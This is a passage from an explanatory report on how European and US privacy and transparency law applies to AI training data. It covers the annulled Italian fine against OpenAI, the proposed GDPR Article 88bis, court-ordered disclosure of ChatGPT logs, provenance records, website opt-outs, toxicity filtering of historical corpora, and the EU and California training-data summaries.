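It is also a poor guide to chatbot conversations. Meta had announced that it would train on adults' conversations with its AI as well as their public posts, but the association limited its application to the posts. The Opinion treats public availability as relevant to what people can expect, and the woman with epilepsy, unlike someone who writes a public comment, had no reason to expect that strangers would read what she wrote.

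### The Italian fine that a court annulled

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained its models without a legal basis, had explained its use of data badly, and had no system for checking users' ages. It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting a data breach in March 2023, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian television and radio, in newspapers and online.

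The Court of Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The Irish regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, more than eight months before the fine.

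The Garante replied that it was punishing violations from before that date and had already sent Ireland the files on continuing violations. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland once the subsidiary gained recognition, however old the violations were. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), regulators elsewhere had already handed over their files on OpenAI.

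So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke the law when it trained the first ChatGPT. That decision is now presumably up to the Irish regulator. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Italian fine was the only final decision any European regulator had made about ChatGPT's launch period, despite investigations in several countries.

Regulators have had more success without fines. The Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and within weeks OpenAI published a privacy notice, introduced age checks and gave users a way to opt out of training. The Irish regulator went to court in August 2024 to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Such agreements quickly change what a company does, but they leave other companies unsure what the law requires, since no court has ruled on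 the arguments.

### Telling people who will receive their words

A company that relies on legitimate interest still has to tell people what it does with their data. The Court of Justice of the EU clarified part of this duty in September 2025. In that case, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names, as SCL's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) recounts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the agency should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

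The court held that the comments were personal data because they expressed their authors' opinions. Replacing names with codes ("pseudonymisation") can make data non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone, but it doesn't remove the duty to inform people about the use of their data. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that this duty depends on the collector's position when the data is collected. The agency knew who had written each comment, so it had to tell the commenters who might receive their comments.

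The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but PayTechLaw's *Milestone in Data Protection* argues that the ruling applies directly to the GDPR because the two laws are so similar. If so, a chatbot company would have to tell users about outside reviewers, such as OpenAI's contractors on Project Lily, when it collects their conversations, even if the reviewers never see usernames. The ruling doesn't require the company to ask permission.

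The duty to inform people is looser for crawled text. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company may not have to inform each person if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, which will often be true of a crawl covering billions of pages. A chatbot company can't easily claim this exception for its own account holders.

### The Council's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding an article to the GDPR that names AI development as a possible legitimate interest. The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, at first opposed it, and in April 2026 Agence Europe ran a report headlined *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By June, Denmark was complaining that without the article it was hard to see any real simplification for AI, according to the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised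 compromise text* (2026). The article came back under Ireland's presidency of the Council, and on 21 October the governments agreed on a position that includes it.

According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new Article 88bis would allow companies to use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The table compares Article 88bis with current law and with the Commission's proposal. *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, from Digital Watch, describes the safeguards in the Commission's proposal.

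| | Current law | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Companies use it, but its scope is disputed | Named in the law | Named in the law |
| Balance against the person's rights | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object | Company can refuse if it has compelling reasons | Unconditional | The existing right |
| Special categories | Forbidden without an exception | New exception where removal isn't feasible | New exception for incidental traces only |
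| Definition of personal data | Broad | Narrower | Unchanged, with new rules on pseudonymised data |

Under the Council's exception, a company could not deliberately collect special category data for training. If it found such data, it would have to delete them. If deletion wasn't technically possible, it would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The health question may not count as an incidental trace, because chatbot companies know that people ask about their health even if the companies don't request that information. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes an earlier draft that excluded data collected through users' prompts from the exception. Cornelißen's summary of the October text mentions no such exclusion. Whether the final law contains one could matter more to chatbot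 users than the rest of the article.

The governments present the package as a way to cut costs. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes Ireland's minister for European affairs, who expects the package to "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" without abandoning existing policy goals. RTÉ reported that Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible, had earlier told reporters that legitimate interest was already part of the GDPR and that this would not change.

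noyb objects that the safeguards are empty. The Council's text refers to the right to object and to the duty to take technical and organisational measures, but both would apply even if the text didn't mention them. That is correct, and on the right to object the Council offers people less than the Commission did. noyb also complains that the Commission carried out no assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

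Its broader claim, that using personal data for AI would "automatically be lawful", seems too strong. According to Cornelißen, the article relies on the existing ground of legitimate interest, so a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, made a more careful objection to an earlier draft, warning that such an article could create a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse. A court balancing the woman's privacy against a company's interest might well give that interest more weight if the law mentions it by name.

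If McGrath is right that companies can already rely on legitimate interest, the new article does little except reduce legal doubt. The EU's data protection authorities made roughly this point in February 2026 when they advised that the article was unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Reducing doubt has some value, since companies and their critics have argued about the question for years, but lawmakers could do that and still keep the unconditional right to object that the Commission proposed.

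Protections for children are also disputed. In ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), teachers' unions criticised a leaked September draft for dropping the Commission's proposed exclusion for children. The general balancing test already gives children's interests particular weight, but the unions consider this too vague to protect pupils whose schools use commercial software.

None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions then have to negotiate a common text with the Commission's help. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Parliament's political groups still disagreed widely in early October, so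 the article could still be changed or dropped.

### The United States

Under American law, by contrast, a company generally needs no legal ground to use personal data. The main questions are whether a specific law forbids the use and whether the company has broken a promise.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. In February 2024 it warned that a company might violate this ban by quietly rewriting its privacy terms to train AI on data it already had. Anthropic's switch to opt-out in 2025 differed because the company announced it beforehand. The FTC can also demand that a company delete its models, a remedy European regulators have rarely tried. In a 2021 settlement it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

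About twenty US states have general privacy laws. Most require consent for sensitive data, including data on health, religion and sexual orientation. California instead lets people limit how companies use it. For other data, people can typically opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, but not of a company training its own model. The laws also mostly exempt publicly available information, so they have much less effect on web crawls than the GDPR does.

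American courts can also compel companies to hand over users' conversations. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations to search for evidence that people had used the chatbot to get around the newspaper's paywall, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025). The newspaper had originally asked for 1.4 billion. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the 20 million in November 2025, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

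The conversations are a random sample from consumer accounts, dated December 2022 to November 2024. Business accounts are excluded, so business customers again have better protection. OpenAI said it would remove names, passwords and other identifying details before handing them over, and that only the newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would have access. It had offered to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant conversations, but the newspaper refused.

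In its account of the court order, OpenAI mentions no exception for people who had opted out of training. A user's setting limits what the company may choose to do with a conversation, but the company must still obey a court order. The only reliable protection is for the company to no longer have the conversation, which is a reason for short retention periods regardless of one's view of training. OpenAI also asked whether the order violated European privacy law, but answered only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the demand.

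### Where privacy rules affect offensive text

The GDPR has no category for offensive text, but its special categories of personal data include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health, sex life and sexual orientation, which are also the subjects of much abuse. The overlap is partial because the law protects identifiable people, regardless of a text's tone. "All Muslims are criminals" is hateful, but it is not personal data because it identifies nobody. A friendly sentence can contain special category data, as "My neighbour Karim Haddad goes to the mosque on Fridays" does by revealing a named person's religion.

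Data protection law would sort the four documents containing a slur differently from any toxicity filter. The bigot's line in the novel raises no privacy issue, because fictional characters have no data protection rights. The forum comment may reveal its target's ethnic origin if readers can tell who the target is. The court judgment, which toxicity filters ought to keep, may also reveal the claimant's ethnic origin. The worker's message may reveal the worker's own ethnic origin and an accusation against the manager.

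For crawled text, the EDPB's draft guidelines advise companies to filter out certain categories of data and avoid websites that routinely contain them. Under the guidelines, these exclusions also count in a company's favour when it weighs its interest against people's rights, so the address blocklists described earlier can help it legally too. If special category data gets through anyway, the board thinks a company might be able to rely on a 2019 ruling about search engines, which applied the ban on processing such data within the limits of an operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The company would have to show that it had tried to prevent the data's collection and spread.

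The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. The board recommends collecting it from reliable sources, recording the date and checking it before training. The accuracy requirement gives companies a reason besides rudeness to exclude abusive posts about named people, since a post calling someone a paedophile, for example, may well be false.

A crude privacy filter could delete harmless text along with harmful text, as crude toxicity filters do. If a developer deleted every sentence in which a name appeared near a word such as "gay", "Jewish" or "disabled", it would remove outing and harassment, but also wedding announcements, obituaries and people's accounts of their own lives. The GDPR has an exception for special category data that people have clearly made public themselves. This should cover a blogger who writes openly about her faith, but it wouldn't cover a neighbour's post about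 her. To apply the exception, a developer would have to know whether a page's author is also the person it describes.

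## What records of provenance can and cannot show

A developer can't apply that exception, or reliably remove someone's writing on request, without a record of where each document came from. A few open corpora have good records, but the summaries that governments now require are much less detailed.

### Tracing one sentence

Suppose a model, given the opening of a sentence about a town councillor, finishes it with an ethnic slur and a false claim that she went to prison for fraud. She wants to know where this came from and to have it removed. The developer searches the corpus for the phrase and finds it in a forum comment. A full record for that document might look like this (the entries are invented):

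| Part of the record | Entry | What someone can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Common Crawl, June 2024 archive | Download the same archive and check the page |
| Site and address | A thread on a local news forum | Ask the forum to delete the original |
| Author | A username | Ask the forum to contact the writer |
| Date saved | 14 June 2024 | Compare the saved page with later versions |
| Terms of use | Crawling allowed, commercial reuse forbidden | Object to the use on the forum's behalf |
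| Filters applied | Toxicity score 0.31, threshold 0.4 | See why the comment stayed, and check others with similar scores |
| Text removed | One phone number and one sentence | See how the document differs from the saved page |
| Copies merged | Two other addresses | Find the document from any address where it appeared |

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) describes a search engine for ROOTS, the corpus used to train the language model BLOOM. It returns short passages that users can trace to their place in the corpus, with links to the original documents where possible. Users can also flag passages that may infringe someone's privacy or intellectual property.

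Finding the comment wouldn't prove that the model learned the claim from it, because the model might have combined a common slur with news reports about another councillor's conviction. A search that found nothing wouldn't rule out a source in the training data, since the model could have paraphrased it. Deleting the comment would protect her only from models trained afterwards.

Provenance records often become incomplete when developers merge collections and remove duplicates. Suppose the comment appeared on the forum, on a site that copies forum threads, and inside another user's reply. A program that removes identical documents would keep one of the first two and discard the other. If it kept the copying site's version and recorded only that site's address, the comment would stay in the corpus even if the forum later asked the developer to drop all its pages. Storing the discarded addresses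 with the remaining copy would fix this with little effort. The reply is harder to handle because it is a different document that quotes the comment. The councillor may not want the reply removed if it quotes the comment to condemn it.

Rewriting also makes text harder to trace. A search for the original words won't find a rewritten page unless the developer has stored a link between the two, and text that a model generates from scratch has no original page. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra partly on material generated by GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If one of those models learned a false claim from a web page and repeated it in that material, even a perfect record of GPT-6 Astra's own corpus wouldn't lead back to the page.

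### Datasheets and ROOTS

Early efforts to standardise documentation dealt with whole datasets. In a datasheet, a form that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, a dataset's makers explain why and how they assembled it, what it contains and how people should use it. The Pile has one. Stranisci and Hardmeier say that datasheets, and a similar form for models, led to a first wave of thorough documentation, before reports became more generic. Even a thorough datasheet couldn't help the councillor find the one comment she is looking for, because it describes the dataset as a whole.

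The ROOTS corpus came out of BigScience, a year-long research project that began in May 2021 and drew more than a thousand participants. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the researchers stored the text of each document they gathered from existing datasets with enough information to trace it to its source. The corpus holds 1.6 terabytes in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants selected and documented the sources of 62% of it, and the rest came from a web crawl that native speakers helped to filter.

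The 62% overstates the effect of the community's choices. Participants' suggestions and source lists produced 614 website names. BigScience looked these sites up in Common Crawl's archives rather than crawling them itself, and the archives had no matching pages for 48 of them. Another 27 yielded no ordinary web pages. After cleaning, the team dropped every site with less than two megabytes of text (roughly 300,000 words of English), which left 147 collections. A small community's website is probably more likely than a newspaper's to fall below that limit. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, took part in the hackathons, yet the languages the paper groups under Africa supplied only 0.4 gigabytes, or about 0.03% of the corpus.

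The documentation is good enough to reveal mistakes. For example, Laurençon and colleagues report that a bug limited the code they collected from GitHub to GPL-licensed files. An outsider could not have learned this from a statement that the corpus "includes source code".

BigScience also planned how people would control the data after collection, with separate working groups on governance, privacy and the law in different countries. *The ROOTS Search Tool* describes a framework for governing web-scale data while respecting the rights of the people in it, but says that ROOTS used only part of that framework. Researchers have to apply for access to the full corpus, and anyone who wants the large public portion must first commit to an ethical charter. Because these rules limit who can check the text as well as who can misuse it, the search tool is more important.

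### Websites that changed their minds

A record of the terms of use soon goes out of date, because websites change what they allow. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training data, measured how fast this was happening. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined 14,000 websites whose pages appear in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They used archived copies to follow each site's robots.txt file and terms of service month by month from January 2016 to April 2024. (The initiative had earlier audited the licences of popular datasets, and found that hosting sites often omitted them or got them wrong.)

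In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from sites whose robots.txt files fully blocked an AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share had risen to 5–7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. The increase began just after OpenAI and Google introduced named crawlers that sites could block.

In those figures, a site counts as restricted if it blocks at least one of the AI organisations, so most of this text wasn't closed to all of them. Among C4's largest sites, the ones that blocked OpenAI held 25.9% of the text. The figure was 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such gaps favour less well-known developers, since a site's owner can only block a crawler whose name they know.

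Terms of service were much stricter than robots.txt files. They restricted how others could use 45–55% of the text, and they often conflicted with the same site's robots.txt file. Most crawlers can't read these terms and so ignore them, although the terms may be easier to enforce in court. A useful record would therefore include both the terms and the robots.txt file, with dates.

Most of the restrictions came after the crawls. Common Crawl saved C4's pages in April 2019, when few sites had any reason to forbid AI training. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found a similar pattern in CommonPool, a collection of captioned images drawn from Common Crawl. Although Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, the researchers found its crawler named in about 353,000 of the sites' robots.txt files. They suspect that many owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages.

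A developer has to decide whether permission at the time of the crawl is enough. The makers of Apertus decided it wasn't. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* reports that they applied websites' opt-outs as of January 2025 to all the older crawls they used. This is a fairer reading of what website owners want, and the developer only has to keep each page's address to do it, but the forum's users and the councillor still have no say.

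Respecting these restrictions also changes what a model is trained on. By April 2024, news sites that fully blocked an AI crawler held nearly 45% of the news text from the largest sites, up from 3% a year earlier. Forums and social media also contributed to the rise in restrictions. Longpre and colleagues expect corpora built within the restrictions to contain a larger share of text from shops and organisations' own websites. Such a corpus might well contain fewer quarrels, but it would also lose reporting on riots, trials and hate groups. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect on offensive content. The audit's figures are more than two years old, so the shares today may be quite different.

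### Lawful sources with old prejudices

Some developers avoid the problem of permission by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for anyone to use. The French company Pleias assembled Common Corpus this way, and the research group EleutherAI and its partners released a similar corpus, the Common Pile, in 2025. The copyright status of text in these corpora is unusually clear, but a licence doesn't show whether the people described in a document agreed to anything or whether the document is racist.

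In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), some of them at Pleias, studied toxic content in Common Corpus. The corpus consisted largely of books and periodicals, and most of its texts dated from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A newspaper from 1880 may be legal to copy because of its age, and for the same reason may contain views that no modern editor would print.

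Modern filters work badly on old text. Arnett and colleagues tried a classifier trained on recent web text, and it gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters or with words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists fail too. In one newspaper collection, "bitch" appeared often and always referred to a dog or another animal. Many of the documents are also scans, and the software that converts them to text garbles words. Earlier research found that such errors make toxicity classifiers less accurate, and an obvious reason is that a filter can't recognise a garbled slur.

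The team therefore built a new classifier, Celadon, and trained it to imitate ratings from a language model, Llama 3.1. Llama rated two million passages in nine languages on a scale of 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Celadon can process 100,000 passages in five minutes, while Llama takes almost three and a half hours.

Llama generally gave fewer than 5% of passages a score above 0 in any category except violence, where it flagged almost any description of a violent event. In each collection, 0–3% of passages scored 3, the score for text that openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. These rates depend on the accuracy of Llama's scores, and people labelled only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose the model and refine its instructions. Celadon's accuracy of 70–75%, after weighting for how rare high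 scores are, measures its agreement with Llama, not with human readers.

Old text is scarce, so the researchers wanted to delete as little as possible. If a passage's five scores add up to 7 or more, a language model rewrites it. If the total is 4 to 6, or any single score is 3, the passage stays and gets a content warning. A column that promotes hatred of an ethnic group (3) and calls for violence against its members (3) totals 6, so it stays as written, with a warning. A passage with three scores of 2 and one of 1 totals 7 and gets rewritten, though nothing in it is as bad. Using the highest score instead of the sum would avoid this.

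Rewriting also weakens the corpus as a historical record. A rewritten column from 1880 no longer shows exactly what was written then, so its original date and title would mislead readers unless the record mentioned the change. A developer who combines old books with crawled pages would probably need a separate classifier for each, since *Common Corpus* (2025) warns that the Celadon classifier may not work on web text.

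### The European summaries

Most of the records described so far are voluntary. The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a much shorter record, a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out a "common minimal baseline" for this summary. The requirement covers models released since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, according to PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025).

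For the first year, companies could largely ignore the duty. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026. Five days later, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, reported 39 summaries. By early December the lab had found 80. The threat of fines probably helped, though some of the rise may reflect better searching, since the lab says it came across several summaries almost by accident.

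AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists another 46 models that have no summary but seem to need one. This count is preliminary, and a summary for a related model might legally cover some of them. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

The lab also grades summaries separately for transparency and usefulness. Of the 64 it has graded, those for Apertus and Pleias's models earned an A+ for usefulness. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, but its specific complaints are easy to check. In August it found that most companies named Common Crawl without saying which monthly archives they had used, and that none had listed the websites they crawled, although the template calls for them. Without those details, the councillor couldn't tell whether a company had ever collected data from the forum.

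Readers can also learn little about offensive text from the template, because lawmakers had other purposes in mind. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. The template has a field for the removal of illegal content, but abusive but lawful text fits only in general descriptions or in an optional box at the end.

### Two summaries compared

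OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-6 Astra puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and repeatedly says the company filtered its data for "quality and safety". For illegal content, it says the measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. The summary doesn't show which of these methods OpenAI used or how much it removed. OpenAI wrote "N/A" in the optional box where it could have described how it handles lawful but hateful text.

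OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing. The company answered no when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on people's interactions with the model, presumably because nobody outside the company could use it before its release. It answered yes for interactions with its other services and products, and named ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer would think that OpenAI hadn't used ChatGPT conversations. Under the second answer, OpenAI explains only that it "may use" interactions, subject to settings and opt-outs, without giving dates or the number of conversations.

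In the summary, OpenAI gives the period of its web crawling as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure under California law puts the start of data collection at around 2018. The dates may refer to different events, such as when somebody first saved a page and when OpenAI obtained it.

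The summary for Apertus 1.5, from the Swiss AI Initiative (2026), describes about 17 trillion tokens from public datasets, mostly web documents in more than 1,000 languages. The Initiative filtered the data for compliance with robots.txt and, "when applicable", for personal information, a qualifier no clearer than OpenAI's "may include". A corpus of public datasets shouldn't contain private conversations that a company collected from its own users, though it could contain conversations that people volunteered to publish, as in WildChat.

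A vague phrase matters more in the summary for GPT-6 Astra, because readers have nothing else to consult. The Swiss developers promise that others can inspect and reproduce their training data, so readers of their summary should be able to clear up a vague phrase by taking the time to check the data.

### California's law and the trade-secret objection

California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary since 1 January 2026 for systems released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints the twelve topics a developer must cover. They include the sources or owners of its datasets, whether the datasets include personal information, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them. A developer could meet the requirement about cleaning by saying that it removed harmful text to make the model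 safer. The list doesn't require it to say how much text it removed or what test it used.

The first disclosures were brief, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's as broad and general. But OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* states more plainly than the company's European summary that users are a source, listing information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate".

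xAI, which makes Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint, which describes them as "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company says that revealing the sources, sizes and types of its data would amount to the state taking its property. It also says the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In its appeal, xAI adds that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

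California replies that it asks only for a high-level description, and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to publish. Judge Jesus Bernal largely agreed in March 2026 and refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". He also thought it implausible that such a summary would be useless to every consumer. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, and said the case might still show that the summaries are of little use. A federal appeals court heard the dispute over the suspension on 18 November. It had not ruled by the 28th, and the law remains in force.

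*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group that supports the law, also points out that xAI is claiming secrecy for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. This is a fair point about the individual documents, but it doesn't fully answer xAI, because a company can have a legitimate secret in how it selects and combines public material.

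The objection is much stronger against a full record than against a summary. A complete list of websites, with the filters and the amount taken from each, would save a competitor a lot of work, while phrases like "publicly available data" and "data from our users" would save it none. But any disclosure general enough not to harm the company is also too general to help the councillor.

A developer could still answer her without disclosing everything in its corpus. It could let people ask privately whether the corpus contains a particular page or a passage about them, and answer only for that page or passage. To stop a competitor from mapping the corpus one address at a time, it could limit the number of requests and check that the person asking owns the site or is the person described. Anthropic already has a similar procedure for privacy requests about personal data in its training material,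 including data from public websites. Regulators could require such a service and have auditors who are bound to secrecy test it with pages they know are in the corpus. The developer would also have to keep the addresses of merged copies. Otherwise it could truthfully tell the forum that it holds none of the forum's pages while still training on the comment.
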